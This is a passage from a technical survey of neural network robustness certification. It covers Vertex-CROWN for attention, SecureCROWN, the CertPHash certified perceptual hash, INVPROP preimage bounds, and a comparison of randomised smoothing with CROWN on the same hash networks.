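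Only the dividing point between low and high scores is unknown. The algorithm sorts the K tokens by coefficient and tries every dividing point, which gives K + 1 candidates. For 49 tokens, that is 50 candidates instead of the 2⁴⁹ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

As an example, take three tokens with coefficients −1, 0 and 2, and let each e^(s_j) lie between 1 and 3:

| Tokens with the highest score | Weighted average |
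|---|---|
| None | (−1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0.33 |
| First | (−3 + 0 + 2)/5 = −0.20 |
| First and second | (−3 + 0 + 2)/7 = −0.14 |
| All | (−3 + 0 + 6)/9 = 0.33 |

The exact minimum is −0.20. Bounding each weight separately would give −0.31, because it would allow the first weight to be 0.6 while the third is 1/7.

No method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score intervals can give a tighter bound. That would require information this step discards, such as the fact that a change to the image raises one score only when it lowers another.

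Vertex-CROWN is the verifier built around this calculation. It gets the score intervals from CROWN, and when more layers follow the attention, it computes an ordinary CROWN bound as well and keeps the better of the two. These are the certified percentages for perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Model | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
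| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, full transformer block | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, full transformer block | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The MNIST percentages are out of correctly classified images, while those in the last two rows are out of all images. The Fashion-MNIST model is 70.8% accurate, and the CIFAR-10 model is only 34.6% accurate.

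On some small attention models, Vertex-CROWN also beat branch and bound. In one setting it certified 62.5% of the cases, compared with 50.0% for branch and bound with a 600-second limit. Vertex-CROWN took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch and bound took several minutes. Vertex-CROWN trails α-CROWN on one block with a residual connection, where the slopes matter more, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it consistently matches or outperforms α-CROWN.

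All of these models have a single transformer block, and a standard block of the size used for Fashion-MNIST has about 8,000 weights. The experiments show that softmax was a major source of looseness, but not what happens when many blocks are stacked.

### The largest certified networks

Parameter counts are a rough measure of progress in certification. The counts for the two text models are estimates based on their layer widths and exclude the word vectors.

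| Network | Parameters | What verifiers can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the 2026 competition | under 80,000 | 123 of 200 instances at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 |
| TinyBERT | 4.6 million | Small ℓ1 balls around one word |
| Six-layer sentiment classifier | 9.4 million | Small ℓ1 balls around one word |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | All 18 competition instances solved, some for a single pixel |
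| Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues | up to 2 billion | 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 |

As of late 2026, the largest networks with useful deterministic certificates appear to be the Lipschitz networks, which don't need CROWN. The largest network of ordinary design with useful certificates from bound propagation seems to be VGG-16.

VGG-16 has about 3.2 million neurons in its first layer alone, far too many to bound each in terms of another layer that size. But changing one pixel can affect at most 3×3 positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of these neurons, and the rest stay constant. The affected region grows in later layers, but the verifier starts with a very small problem. This result therefore doesn't mean that the verifier could certify VGG-16 when every pixel can change by a visible amount.

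Many deployed vision models are no larger than this. ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters, and the large version of the original vision transformer has about 300 million. Language models are much larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, an open model Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. That is roughly 100,000 times as many as the six-layer sentiment classifier has.

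### Verifying a model without seeing it

CROWN needs the network's weights and the exact input, but companies often keep their weights secret, and an input such as a medical scan may be private. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets a model owner and a data owner compute a bound together without revealing the weights or the input.

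The two parties split every number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and each party holds one share. They can add numbers without communicating, but each multiplication requires an exchange of messages and some random data prepared in advance. Choosing lines is also a problem, because checking openly whether a neuron is stable would reveal information about it. SecureCROWN instead computes the slope of every ReLU with the same formula,

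ReLU(u)/(ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001).

This gives a slope of 0 for a neuron that is always off, almost 1 for one that is always on, and almost u/(u − l) for an unstable one. Like Fast-Lin, it uses the same slope for the upper and lower lines.

| Network | Time per bound | Data exchanged | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | from 0.1 s | 0.8 MB | 0.2 s, 39 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 200 neurons | 151–200 s | 604 MB | 71 s, 31 GB |

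Each bound covers the margin against one other class. Ordinary CROWN needs no data exchange or preparation of this kind. Song and colleagues don't report ordinary CROWN's running time, so the figures don't give a slowdown factor.

The bounds gave the same verification results as ordinary CROWN in every test, but they are not strictly sound because the constant 0.0001 puts some upper lines slightly below the ReLU. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the result when the margin is very close to zero, and leave a correction to future work.

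The protocol also assumes that both parties follow it. It currently treats a convolution as a full matrix, so it can't use the patches that save memory in ordinary verification. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose layers have up to 65,536 neurons, Song and colleagues expect the parties to exchange terabytes of data.

### Will certification scale, and should it?

There are good reasons to expect progress to continue. Batching and convolution patches make memory less of an obstacle, and graphics processors keep improving. The work on attention shows that some of the looseness in the bounds was avoidable, since an exact softmax bound takes almost no time to compute. Researchers can also train or design networks to be certifiable, which has helped with image classifiers far more than better verifiers have. Nobody has yet shown how much this would help with a large transformer.

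Depth is the main reason for doubt. On Yelp, the certified radius fell by more than half with each added layer. If it only halved with each layer, a 32-layer model would have a radius about two billion times smaller than a one-layer model. This is a crude extrapolation from three small models, and tighter planes slow the decline. But even with a much slower decline, the radius would be very small at that depth.

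A more basic objection is that a ball around one input is the wrong thing to certify for a language model. Almost none of the points in a ball around a word's vector are the vectors of other words. Someone attacking a chatbot rewrites the prompt or adds whole sentences, and no small ball contains those changes. A certificate for one prompt also doesn't cover other prompts. The desired output is harder to define too, because a classifier should keep its answer, but a chatbot can reword its reply harmlessly, and a reply that never changes can still be harmful.

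Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that research on large language models has moved to other kinds of guarantees. Erase-and-Check, for example, certifies a filter around the model against adversarial additions of limited length. Other methods give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts or monitor the system's actions as it runs. None of these methods proves anything about the worst-case behaviour of the transformer itself.

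The objection applies to norm balls more than to bound propagation. For example, Xu and colleagues computed linear bounds for synonym replacements, which an attacker can make in practice. The method still requires specifying the possible changes in advance, which is feasible for synonyms but not for every way of rephrasing a request.

Norm balls fit images better, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly. But the radius has to be large enough to matter. If a change with an ℓ2 norm of 36/255 is spread evenly over a 224×224 image, each value changes by less than a tenth of one colour level.

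## CertPHash, a perceptual hash verified with CROWN

Perceptual hashing avoids some of the difficulties of verifying large models, because the networks can be small and the inputs are images. CertPHash, which Yang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, was the first perceptual hash with proved limits on the effect of changes to an image. Huan Zhang, the first author of the CROWN paper, is one of its five authors.

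### Imitating PDQ and PhotoDNA

CROWN needs a neural network whose operations it can enclose between lines. PDQ is a fixed calculation, not a neural network, and the documentation of one implementation on pkg.go.dev describes its steps. PDQ shrinks the image, converts it to greyscale and smooths it down to 64×64 pixels. A cosine transform then expresses the result as a sum of wave patterns, and PDQ keeps the coefficients of 256 coarse patterns. Each coefficient becomes one bit of the hash, depending on whether it is above or below the median. PhotoDNA, which produces 144 numbers, isn't a neural network either.

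Yang and colleagues therefore compute the PDQ or PhotoDNA hash of every training image and train a network to reproduce it. Their certificates apply only to the trained networks, not to PDQ or PhotoDNA. A platform that wanted the guarantee would have to replace its hash function with the network and recompute the hashes in its database.

A simple argument could certify PDQ itself. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues write the transform as multiplication by a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Changing the 64×64 grey image by an ℓ2 distance of ε therefore moves each coefficient, and the median, by at most ε. A bit can flip only if its coefficient is within 2ε of the median, so counting these bits gives an upper limit on the change in the hash. But Jiang and colleagues found that most coefficients are close to the median. This limits what the argument can prove, and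 they consider it the main reason attacks on PDQ succeed.

Two hashes match if their ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, is at most a threshold. Yang and colleagues use 1,800 for PhotoDNA, an average difference of 12.5 per coordinate. For PDQ, the distance is the number of differing bits, and they use a threshold of 90 out of 256, while the PDQ documentation recommends 31. A higher threshold makes it easier to rule out evasion but harder to rule out collisions.

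### The three losses

A network that gave every image the same hash could never be evaded, but it would also match every pair of images. Training must therefore keep altered copies together and different images apart. Yang and colleagues minimise

L_evasion + λ·L_collision + μ·L_functionality,

where λ and μ are fixed weights at the start of training.

The evasion loss is an upper bound on the distance between the network's output and the target hash t, over all inputs in the ball. The auto_LiRPA library computes this bound. Yang and colleagues' published example command for COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, uses a CROWN-IBP configuration. As in other certified training, the ball's radius starts at zero and gradually increases. Training also applies up to two random transformations, such as rotation, cropping, colour changes or JPEG compression, to some of the images without changing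 their target hashes.

Evasion depends on how far the perturbed image's hash is from f(x), the network's own hash of the original image, which may differ from t. If every output in the ball is within B of t, any two of them are at most 2B apart. A bound of 45 on the evasion loss for an image would therefore rule out evasion at PDQ's threshold of 90.

The collision loss is

max(0, Δ − D),

where Δ is the match threshold and D is a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of different images after a perturbation. Coordinate ranges can supply such a bound. If a coordinate lies in [10, 14] for one image and [20, 25] for another, the two hashes differ by at least 6 in that coordinate, and the verifier can add up these gaps. The loss is zero once D reaches the threshold. The published formula averages the distance over pairs of images, which would allow distant pairs to compensate for close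 ones, but the accompanying text describes D as a bound for each pair.

The functionality loss consists of two penalties on the hidden layers. One discourages wide intervals and equals max(0, τ − w₀/w), where w₀ is the initial average width and w is the average width in a given layer. With τ = 0.5, for example, it applies only when the intervals have more than doubled in width. The other penalty keeps the contributions of active and inactive neurons balanced. The weight μ falls to zero while the radius rises, so the last stage of training uses only the evasion and collision losses.

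Yang and colleagues varied these settings on COCO. False matches were common without the collision loss, and the network recognised far fewer flipped or cropped copies without the functionality loss. Training with up to five transformations instead of two produced false matches for 4% to 10% of pairs, perhaps because the outputs became too similar.

### Proving that an image cannot evade

Let y = f(x) be the network's hash of the original image. CROWN computes a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate of the hash over the whole ball. Coordinate i can then move away from yᵢ by at most

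max(uᵢ − yᵢ, yᵢ − lᵢ).

If these numbers add up to no more than the match threshold, no change within the ball can evade the match.

Here is an invented hash with three coordinates and a threshold of 25:

| Coordinate | Original value | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 105 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 49 | 9 |
| 3 | 60 | 57 | 62 | 3 |

The sum is 20, so every image in the ball matches the original. If a larger ball widened the ranges and the largest changes became 12, 11 and 6, their sum would be 29, which exceeds the threshold, and the result would be inconclusive.

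Yang and colleagues say the condition is easy to check once the output bounds are known, but they don't give a formula for it. The sum above follows directly from the bounds, though it isn't always the tightest choice because it assumes that a single altered image can push every coordinate to its worst value.

Suppose a hash has two coordinates, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z is 0 for the original image and can move anywhere in [−4, 4]. Each coordinate can reach 4, so the sum of the largest changes is 8. But only one of them can be positive at a time, so the true maximum distance is 4. Since neither coordinate is ever negative, the distance from the original hash (0, 0) is simply ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). CROWN's upper lines for this expression add up to

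(0.5z + 2) + (−0.5z + 2) = 4,

which is exact. Bounding the distance as a single output can therefore be better than bounding the coordinates separately, for the same reason that loss fusion helps in training.

The published condition uses the network's unrounded output, which matters for PDQ because its hashes consist of bits. If an output moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the ℓ1 distance grows by 0.02, but rounding would flip the bit. A platform that rounded the outputs would need a different check, such as counting the coordinates whose range includes 0.5.

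### Why CROWN suits hashes

A classifier's certificate compares the score of one class with the scores of the others. A hash has no classes and no correct output that all hash functions share. CROWN still applies because it can bound any network output, and the resulting ranges convert directly into distances. The bounds are also differentiable, so the evasion and collision losses can use them in training.

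CROWN's proof is deterministic and does not slow matching. The ball surrounds the image in the database, so a platform can run the verifier once, when it adds the image. Any later upload within the certified radius will match through an ordinary comparison of hashes. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, has to run the network on many noisy copies of the image for each decision.

CROWN also treats an ℓ2 ball exactly at the input, while plain intervals would first enclose it in a much larger box.

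Finally, the networks are small because they may have to run on phones. Apple's NeuralHash has about 2 million parameters, and the residual network that Yang and colleagues use for photographs has 3 million. The last backward pass needs one row of coefficients per hash coordinate, so it needs 144 rows for PhotoDNA and 256 for PDQ. This is more than the ten or so rows a ten-class classifier needs, but small compared with the number of neurons in a typical hidden layer.

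### Certified no-evasion rates

Yang and colleagues trained the 3-million-parameter network on 60,000 COCO photographs, reduced to 64×64 pixels, with PhotoDNA hashes as targets. For MNIST, they used a four-layer convolutional network and PDQ hashes. They verified the networks on 10,000 test images from each dataset.

They compared CertPHash with two other ways of training the same networks. Ordinary training only reproduces the target hashes. Adversarial training uses the evasion and collision losses, but with perturbations found by attacks instead of certified bounds. The tables give the certified no-evasion rate (CNER), the percentage of images for which the verifier proves that no change within the radius can evade the match. These are the results for ℓ2 balls:

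| Dataset and training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 96.59 | 26.37 | 0.10 | 0 |
| COCO, adversarial at 0.15 | 98.85 | 95.43 | 52.64 | 0 |
| COCO, CertPHash at 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 99.72 | 98.46 |
| COCO, CertPHash at 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.98 | 99.50 |
| COCO, CertPHash at 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, adversarial at 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
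| MNIST, CertPHash at 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, CertPHash at 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83.57 |
| MNIST, CertPHash at 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a radius of 0.2, the verifier certifies no COCO images for the networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and all 10,000 for the CertPHash network trained at 0.15. It certifies 98.46% for the CertPHash network trained at only 0.05. The paper's text gives 0% for adversarial training at a radius of 0.15, but its results table gives 52.64%.

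Spread evenly over the image, however, a change of 0.2 is less than half a colour level per value. The ℓ∞ results cover more visible changes:

| Dataset and training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 97.40 | 57.28 | 0 | 0 |
| COCO, adversarial at 8/255 | 99.96 | 97.44 | 40.66 | 0.01 |
| COCO, CertPHash at 1/255 | 100 | 100 | 93.93 | 79.51 |
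| COCO, CertPHash at 2/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.14 |
| COCO, CertPHash at 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.66 | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, adversarial at 8/255 | 100 | 99.83 | 0.18 | 0 |
| MNIST, CertPHash at 1/255 | 100 | 100 | 85.75 | 0 |
| MNIST, CertPHash at 2/255 | 100 | 100 | 91.68 | 0 |
| MNIST, CertPHash at 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.90 |

At 8/255, the best ReLU classifier for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of about 36%, while CertPHash had a CNER of 100%. But the tasks are very different, because a classifier must put an image it has never seen into the right class, whereas a hash only has to stay within a fairly large distance of its value for the original image.

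Yang and colleagues suggest that COCO gives higher rates than MNIST because its network is deeper and because PhotoDNA's numbers are harder to disturb than PDQ's bits. The two experiments differ in the images, network, hash and threshold, so they can't show which difference matters most.

### Attacks on the same networks

Even when the CNER is zero, an attacker may be unable to evade some matches. Yang and colleagues also attacked the networks with up to 100 steps of projected gradient descent, using ℓ2 perturbations far larger than the certified radii. All but the ordinary networks had been trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

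| Dataset | Approximate ℓ2 size of the attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 3.7 | 89.24% evaded | 68.80% evaded | 1.01% evaded |
| MNIST | 2.3 | 99.12% evaded | 19.60% evaded | 0% evaded |

On MNIST, the attack on the adversarially trained network failed for about 80% of the images. The attack changed single pixels by up to about 28/255 on average, yet the verifier could not certify any of the images at 8/255. A stronger attack might succeed more often, but the size of the gap suggests that the verifier failed largely because its bounds were loose. On COCO, certified training also helped in actual attacks, reducing successful evasions from 69% to 1%.

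Yang and colleagues also trained CertPHash on 50,000 sexually explicit images and 50,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. With training at 8/255, the verifier certified all 6,000 explicit test images at that radius. An attack altered each of 6,000 face photographs to make it match an explicit image. It succeeded for 0.04% of them with pixel changes of up to 16/255 and for 21.28% with changes of up to 32/255. These faces probably differ more from the explicit images than many harmless uploads do, which makes the test easier for CertPHash to pass.

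### Training cost

All of the training ran on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 minutes | 36 minutes | 35 minutes |
| COCO | 1.2 hours | 6.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Explicit images and faces | 3.1 hours | 14.6 hours | 13.5 hours |

On COCO, each pass through the data took 133 seconds with CertPHash and 105 seconds with ordinary training. CertPHash also made about four times as many passes, which accounted for most of the extra training time. Memory use rose from 2.1 to 2.6 GB. For a network with 100 million parameters, a pass took 566 seconds with CertPHash, 185 with ordinary training and 870 with adversarial training. Yang and colleagues give these times to show that training scales, but they report no certified rates for the larger networks.

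### Finding the inputs that could produce a hash

Evasion verification starts with a set of images and bounds their hashes. For collisions, Yang and colleagues instead start with all the hashes that would match a stored one and compute a region that contains their preimage, which is the set of all images that would produce any of those hashes. This is called inverse verification.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues developed the method, INVPROP, in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), and it is now part of α,β-CROWN. For example, suppose a network has one input x in [−2, 4] and the output ReLU(x), and the output must be at least 2. The inputs that satisfy this are exactly those with x ≥ 2, but the verifier has to compute that limit.

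As β-CROWN does for splits, INVPROP uses a multiplier γ ≥ 0 to include the condition in the expression it bounds. For every input that satisfies the condition, 2 − ReLU(x) is at most 0, so

x ≥ x + γ(2 − ReLU(x)).

The verifier needs a lower bound on the right-hand side over the input range. ReLU(x) has a negative coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with its upper line, (2x + 4)/3, by the sign rule. With γ = 1.5, the x terms on the right-hand side cancel, which leaves x ≥ 1.

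This limit is valid but not exact, so INVPROP repeats the calculation for x in [1, 4]. The ReLU is always on in this range, which makes the right-hand side x + γ(2 − x). With γ = 1, this equals 2, the exact limit.

Repetition matters even more in deeper networks. In ordinary CROWN, a layer's bounds depend only on the layers before it. A condition on the output also restricts the hidden layers, so tightening the bounds of any layer can improve those of all the others. In one control problem, Kotha and colleagues used repeated rounds to reduce the volume of the computed region by about four orders of magnitude. They note that computation grows faster with depth than in forward verification, and that in high dimensions the method works best when the region is a box.

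### Certified collisions on MNIST

For each 28×28 MNIST test image, Yang and colleagues computed a box around the preimage of its matching hashes, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 784 pixels. They then checked whether the boxes overlapped. If two boxes do not overlap, no image in the region searched can match both hashes.

This requires so much computation that they did it only for the four-layer MNIST network with ℓ∞ perturbations. To keep the bounds tight, they also restricted the search for each hash to images within 96/255 of the original in every pixel. The table gives the certified no-collision rate for different limits on the hash distance, with CertPHash trained at 8/255:

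| Distance that counts as a match | Ordinary | Adversarial | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 98.25% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 95.72% |
| 90, the threshold for PDQ | 0% | 0% | 95.41% |

The restriction to 96/255 seriously weakens the guarantee. Two of these search regions can overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 192/255 between the original images. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black and white, so two different digits almost always have a pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other. Their regions then cannot overlap, regardless of the network being verified.

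A collision attack can start far from the target, with an image of a different digit, and change that image slightly until its hash matches the target's. In a separate experiment on CertPHash, again trained at 8/255, Yang and colleagues succeeded for 21.36% of the MNIST pairs they attacked, with pixel changes of up to about 13/255 on average. The altered images were still too far from their targets to lie in the targets' search regions, so the certified rate of 95.41% doesn't rule out such collisions.

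The published description also doesn't explain the zeros for the other two networks. Yang and colleagues attribute them to loose bounds, but even the loosest bounds would leave most pairs' search regions separate. The actual test may therefore have differed from the one they describe.

Forward bounds would give a more direct guarantee. In the three-coordinate example, the image's hash stays within [92, 105], [38, 49] and [57, 62]. Suppose the database also contains an unrelated hash, (130, 20, 60). The first coordinate stays at least 25 away from 130, and the second at least 18 away from 20. The total distance is at least 43, which is above the threshold of 25, so no change in the ball can cause this collision. One CROWN calculation per image would be enough to check the image against every hash in a database. The collision loss uses a bound of this kind during training, but Yang and colleagues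 don't report how many images such bounds could certify afterwards.

### Can the hashes still tell images apart?

To test ordinary use, Yang and colleagues applied 16 kinds of transformation to COCO images and measured the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that an image's hash is closer to the hash of its own transformed copy than to that of a different image's transformed copy. CertPHash, trained at 1/255, averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash.

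This measure doesn't depend on the match threshold. If copies were always 5 bits from their originals and different images were always 50 bits apart, the area would be a perfect 1, even though a threshold of 90 would match every pair.

The PDQ imitation shows evidence of this problem. Jiang and colleagues hashed 1,000 COCO images and measured the entropy of each bit, which is 1 if the bit is on for half the images and 0 if it never changes. The average was 1.00 for the original PDQ, but only 0.50 and 0.43 for two CertPHash imitations. If a bit is on for a share p of the images, two randomly chosen images differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half the bit's entropy. The average distance between unrelated images is therefore at most 64 bits for the first imitation and 55 for the second. Both are below the threshold of 90, so a typical pair of unrelated photographs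 could match.

A high CNER is weak evidence that such a hash works well, because a network whose outputs barely vary is easy to certify against evasion. The PhotoDNA imitation, which produced the COCO results above, seems much better. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later found that it matched about 6% of unrelated pairs, while the PDQ imitation matched all of them. Both papers propose competing defences, and neither tested the MNIST network that Yang and colleagues certified.

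### Image size, databases and larger edits

The certificates for photographs apply to 64×64 images. If a platform shrinks larger uploads to that size, the certificate covers some changes to the full-size image, depending on the resizing method. Suppose each pixel of the small image is the average of an 8×8 block in a 512×512 original. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 norm of any change by a factor of at least 8, so a certified radius of 0.2 for the small image guarantees a radius of 1.6 for the large one. The change per pixel is no larger than before, and rounding after the resize would reduce the guarantee slightly. Resizing by sampling single pixels does not increase the radius.

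Yang and colleagues checked for collisions only between images in the MNIST test set. A real database may contain millions of hashes, and nobody knows in advance which harmless images people will upload. Evasion certificates are easier to use because they concern only the images already in the database.

Someone trying to evade a filter can also rotate or crop an image, which usually changes it far more than the certified radii allow. Changing only 1,000 values by ten colour levels each gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.24. CertPHash still performed well on many such edits in tests. The area under the ROC curve stayed above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees and above 0.99 for crops larger than 48×48 pixels, but fell to 0.84 for crops to 32×32. These results cover only the edits tested, and there is no proof for the angles and crops in between. Bound propagation could in principle cover rotations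 too, as it did for the classifiers of Singh and colleagues.

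## CROWN and randomised smoothing compared on the same hashes

To use CertPHash, a platform has to replace its hash function with a newly trained network. DualShield, which Sun and colleagues presented in August 2026, instead adds protection to an existing hash. It certifies matches by randomised smoothing, which needs only the hash function's outputs and so works with any network. Sun and colleagues applied it to eight hashes, including the CertPHash imitations of PhotoDNA and PDQ. They also verified these two imitations with CROWN, so the two kinds of certificate can be compared on the same networks.

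### How noise gives a certified radius

An ordinary matcher compares an upload's hash with a stored hash once. A smoothed matcher makes many noisy copies of the upload, compares each one's hash with the stored hash and returns the majority decision. To make each copy, it adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every colour value.

Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies match, where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the upload with an ℓ2 norm below

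σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority decision. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The proof has four steps:

1. An attack that changes the image by d moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by the length of d, without changing the cloud's shape. To succeed, it must reduce the matching share to one half.
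2. The proof uses no information about the matcher except p, so it has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of matching images. In that arrangement, a flat boundary perpendicular to d separates the matching images from the rest, and the attack heads straight for it.
3. Along the direction of d, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the cloud lies behind the boundary, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original centre.
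4. The matching share falls to one half when the centre reaches the boundary. The attack must therefore have at least that length.

With σ = 0.10, the formula gives these radii:

| Share of noisy copies that match | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.128 |
| 99% | 0.233 |
| 99.9% | 0.309 |

No formula that uses only p and σ can give a larger radius, because the boundary in step 2 could be the real one. For most matchers, the true radius is larger than the formula's. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose majority decision is the same everywhere but whose certified radius at one point can be arbitrarily close to zero.

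The proof behind randomised smoothing doesn't involve the network's layers, so depth adds no relaxation error. Gaussian noise also suits the ℓ2 norm because it is equally strong in every direction, while CROWN's bounds become loose over ℓ2 balls.

### DualShield

DualShield adds noise with σ = 0.10 to both the stored reference image and the upload, and treats the pair as one long input. The attacker can change only the upload, so the pair moves by the same ℓ2 distance as the upload and the formula still applies.

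Smoothing works well only if the matcher tolerates noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore train their classifiers on noisy images. DualShield instead adjusts the reference images before publication and leaves the network unchanged. Sun and colleagues call this hardening. It takes 200 small gradient steps that make noisy near-duplicates match more reliably, with penalties for matching unrelated images and for visible distortion. No colour value may change by more than 16/255. The platform then publishes the hardened image and stores it as the reference.

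Hardening assumes that the attacker starts from the published version. This is realistic for a photographer's new work, but illegal images are already in circulation when a platform adds them to its database. At the 512×512 size that Sun and colleagues use, hardening can move an image by up to 55.6 in ℓ2 distance, so a certified ball of radius 0.3 around the hardened version would usually not contain the original.

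Sun and colleagues tested 300 matching pairs per hash, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO and images generated by Stable Diffusion. These are the results for the six hashes other than CertPHash:

| Hash | Mean radius, smoothing only | CNER at 0.1 | CNER at 0.2 | Mean radius with hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.1685 | 63.7% | 51.3% | 0.2987 |
| DINOHash | 0.2688 | 93.3% | 88.7% | 0.2993 |
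| HybridHash | 0.2773 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 0.2993 |
| SSCD | 0.2151 | 75.3% | 69.0% | 0.2993 |
| SimDINO | 0.2182 | 78.3% | 69.0% | 0.2993 |
| ViT2Hash | 0.2655 | 92.7% | 86.3% | 0.2993 |

The certified no-evasion rates (CNER) in the table are for smoothing only. With hardening, they are 100% at both radii for all six hashes.

Smoothing and hardening seriously weaken some hashes. Cropping an image to 90% of its width and height evaded the original SSCD in 2.0% of cases and the smoothed, hardened version in 79.3%. SSCD's mean certified radius still rose because the certificates don't cover cropping.

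### Results for the CertPHash networks

In an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing gave higher certified accuracy than CROWN. But they smoothed a 20-layer residual network trained on noisy images, while the CROWN results came from an ordinarily trained network with seven fully connected layers. Sun and colleagues applied both methods to the same networks:

| Hash and method | Mean ℓ2 radius | CNER at 0.1 | CNER at 0.2 |
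|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA imitation, CROWN | 0.2968 | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| PhotoDNA imitation, smoothing | 0.2993 | 100% | 100% |
| PDQ imitation, CROWN | 0.1282 | 90.7% | 0% |
| PDQ imitation, smoothing | 0.2993 | 100% | 100% |

Hardening made no difference to the smoothing results for these two networks. Smoothing appears slightly better than CROWN for the PhotoDNA imitation and more than twice as good for the PDQ imitation. However, 0.2993 is the largest radius the smoothing experiment could report for any hash.

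### Why smoothing stops at 0.2993

DualShield can't compute p exactly, so it estimates p from samples. It first uses 100 noisy pairs to see which decision is more common. It then draws 5,000 new pairs and computes a lower limit on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high (α = 0.001).

Even if all 5,000 pairs match, p may be slightly below 1. A matcher with a true share p produces 5,000 matches in a row with probability p^5000. The lower limit is the value at which this probability equals 0.001:

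p = 0.001^(1/5000) ≈ 0.99862.

The radius is then 0.10 × Φ⁻¹(0.99862) ≈ 0.2993. A single failure among the 5,000 pairs would reduce it to 0.290. A mean of 0.2993 therefore implies that at least 298 of the 300 image pairs had no failures. The experiment can't show how much larger their radii would be with more samples.

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of samples:

| Noisy pairs | Largest possible radius |
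|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.246 |
| 5,000 | 0.299 |
| 100,000 | 0.381 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.435 |

More noise raises the ceiling faster, since doubling σ doubles the ceiling, but the matcher may then fail on more of the noisy copies. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifier fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.00. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which is unrelated to DualShield, tries to reduce this loss by choosing a noise level for each input.

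### Did the CROWN search have a limit too?

The code that Yang and colleagues published for CertPHash checks one radius per run, so computing a mean radius requires a search. Sun and colleagues don't state the largest radius they tried, but their results for the PhotoDNA imitation suggest it was 0.3.

The no-evasion rates imply that CROWN certified 299 of the 300 pairs at 0.1 and 295 at 0.2, so one radius was below 0.1 and four were between 0.1 and 0.2. These five add up to between 0.4 and 0.9. The mean of 0.2968 implies a total of about 89.04 for all 300 pairs, so the other 295 must average between 0.299 and 0.301. Certified radii normally vary from image to image, so without a cap it would be quite a coincidence for them to average almost exactly 0.3. Sun and colleagues also treat 0.3 as a full score in their summary charts.

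If there was a cap, the two means for the PhotoDNA imitation can't show which method would certify larger radii. They differ mainly because CROWN failed to certify five pairs at 0.2. The PDQ imitation is more informative because CROWN certified no pair at 0.2, so its radii were all well below any cap at 0.3. Taken at face value, smoothing's mean radius for the PDQ imitation is at least 2.3 times CROWN's.

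### The size of the image

Even the result for the PDQ imitation depends on which image the radii refer to. Smoothing adds noise to the 512×512 image, but the CertPHash network for photographs takes 64×64 images. Sun and colleagues don't specify the image size for the CROWN radii.

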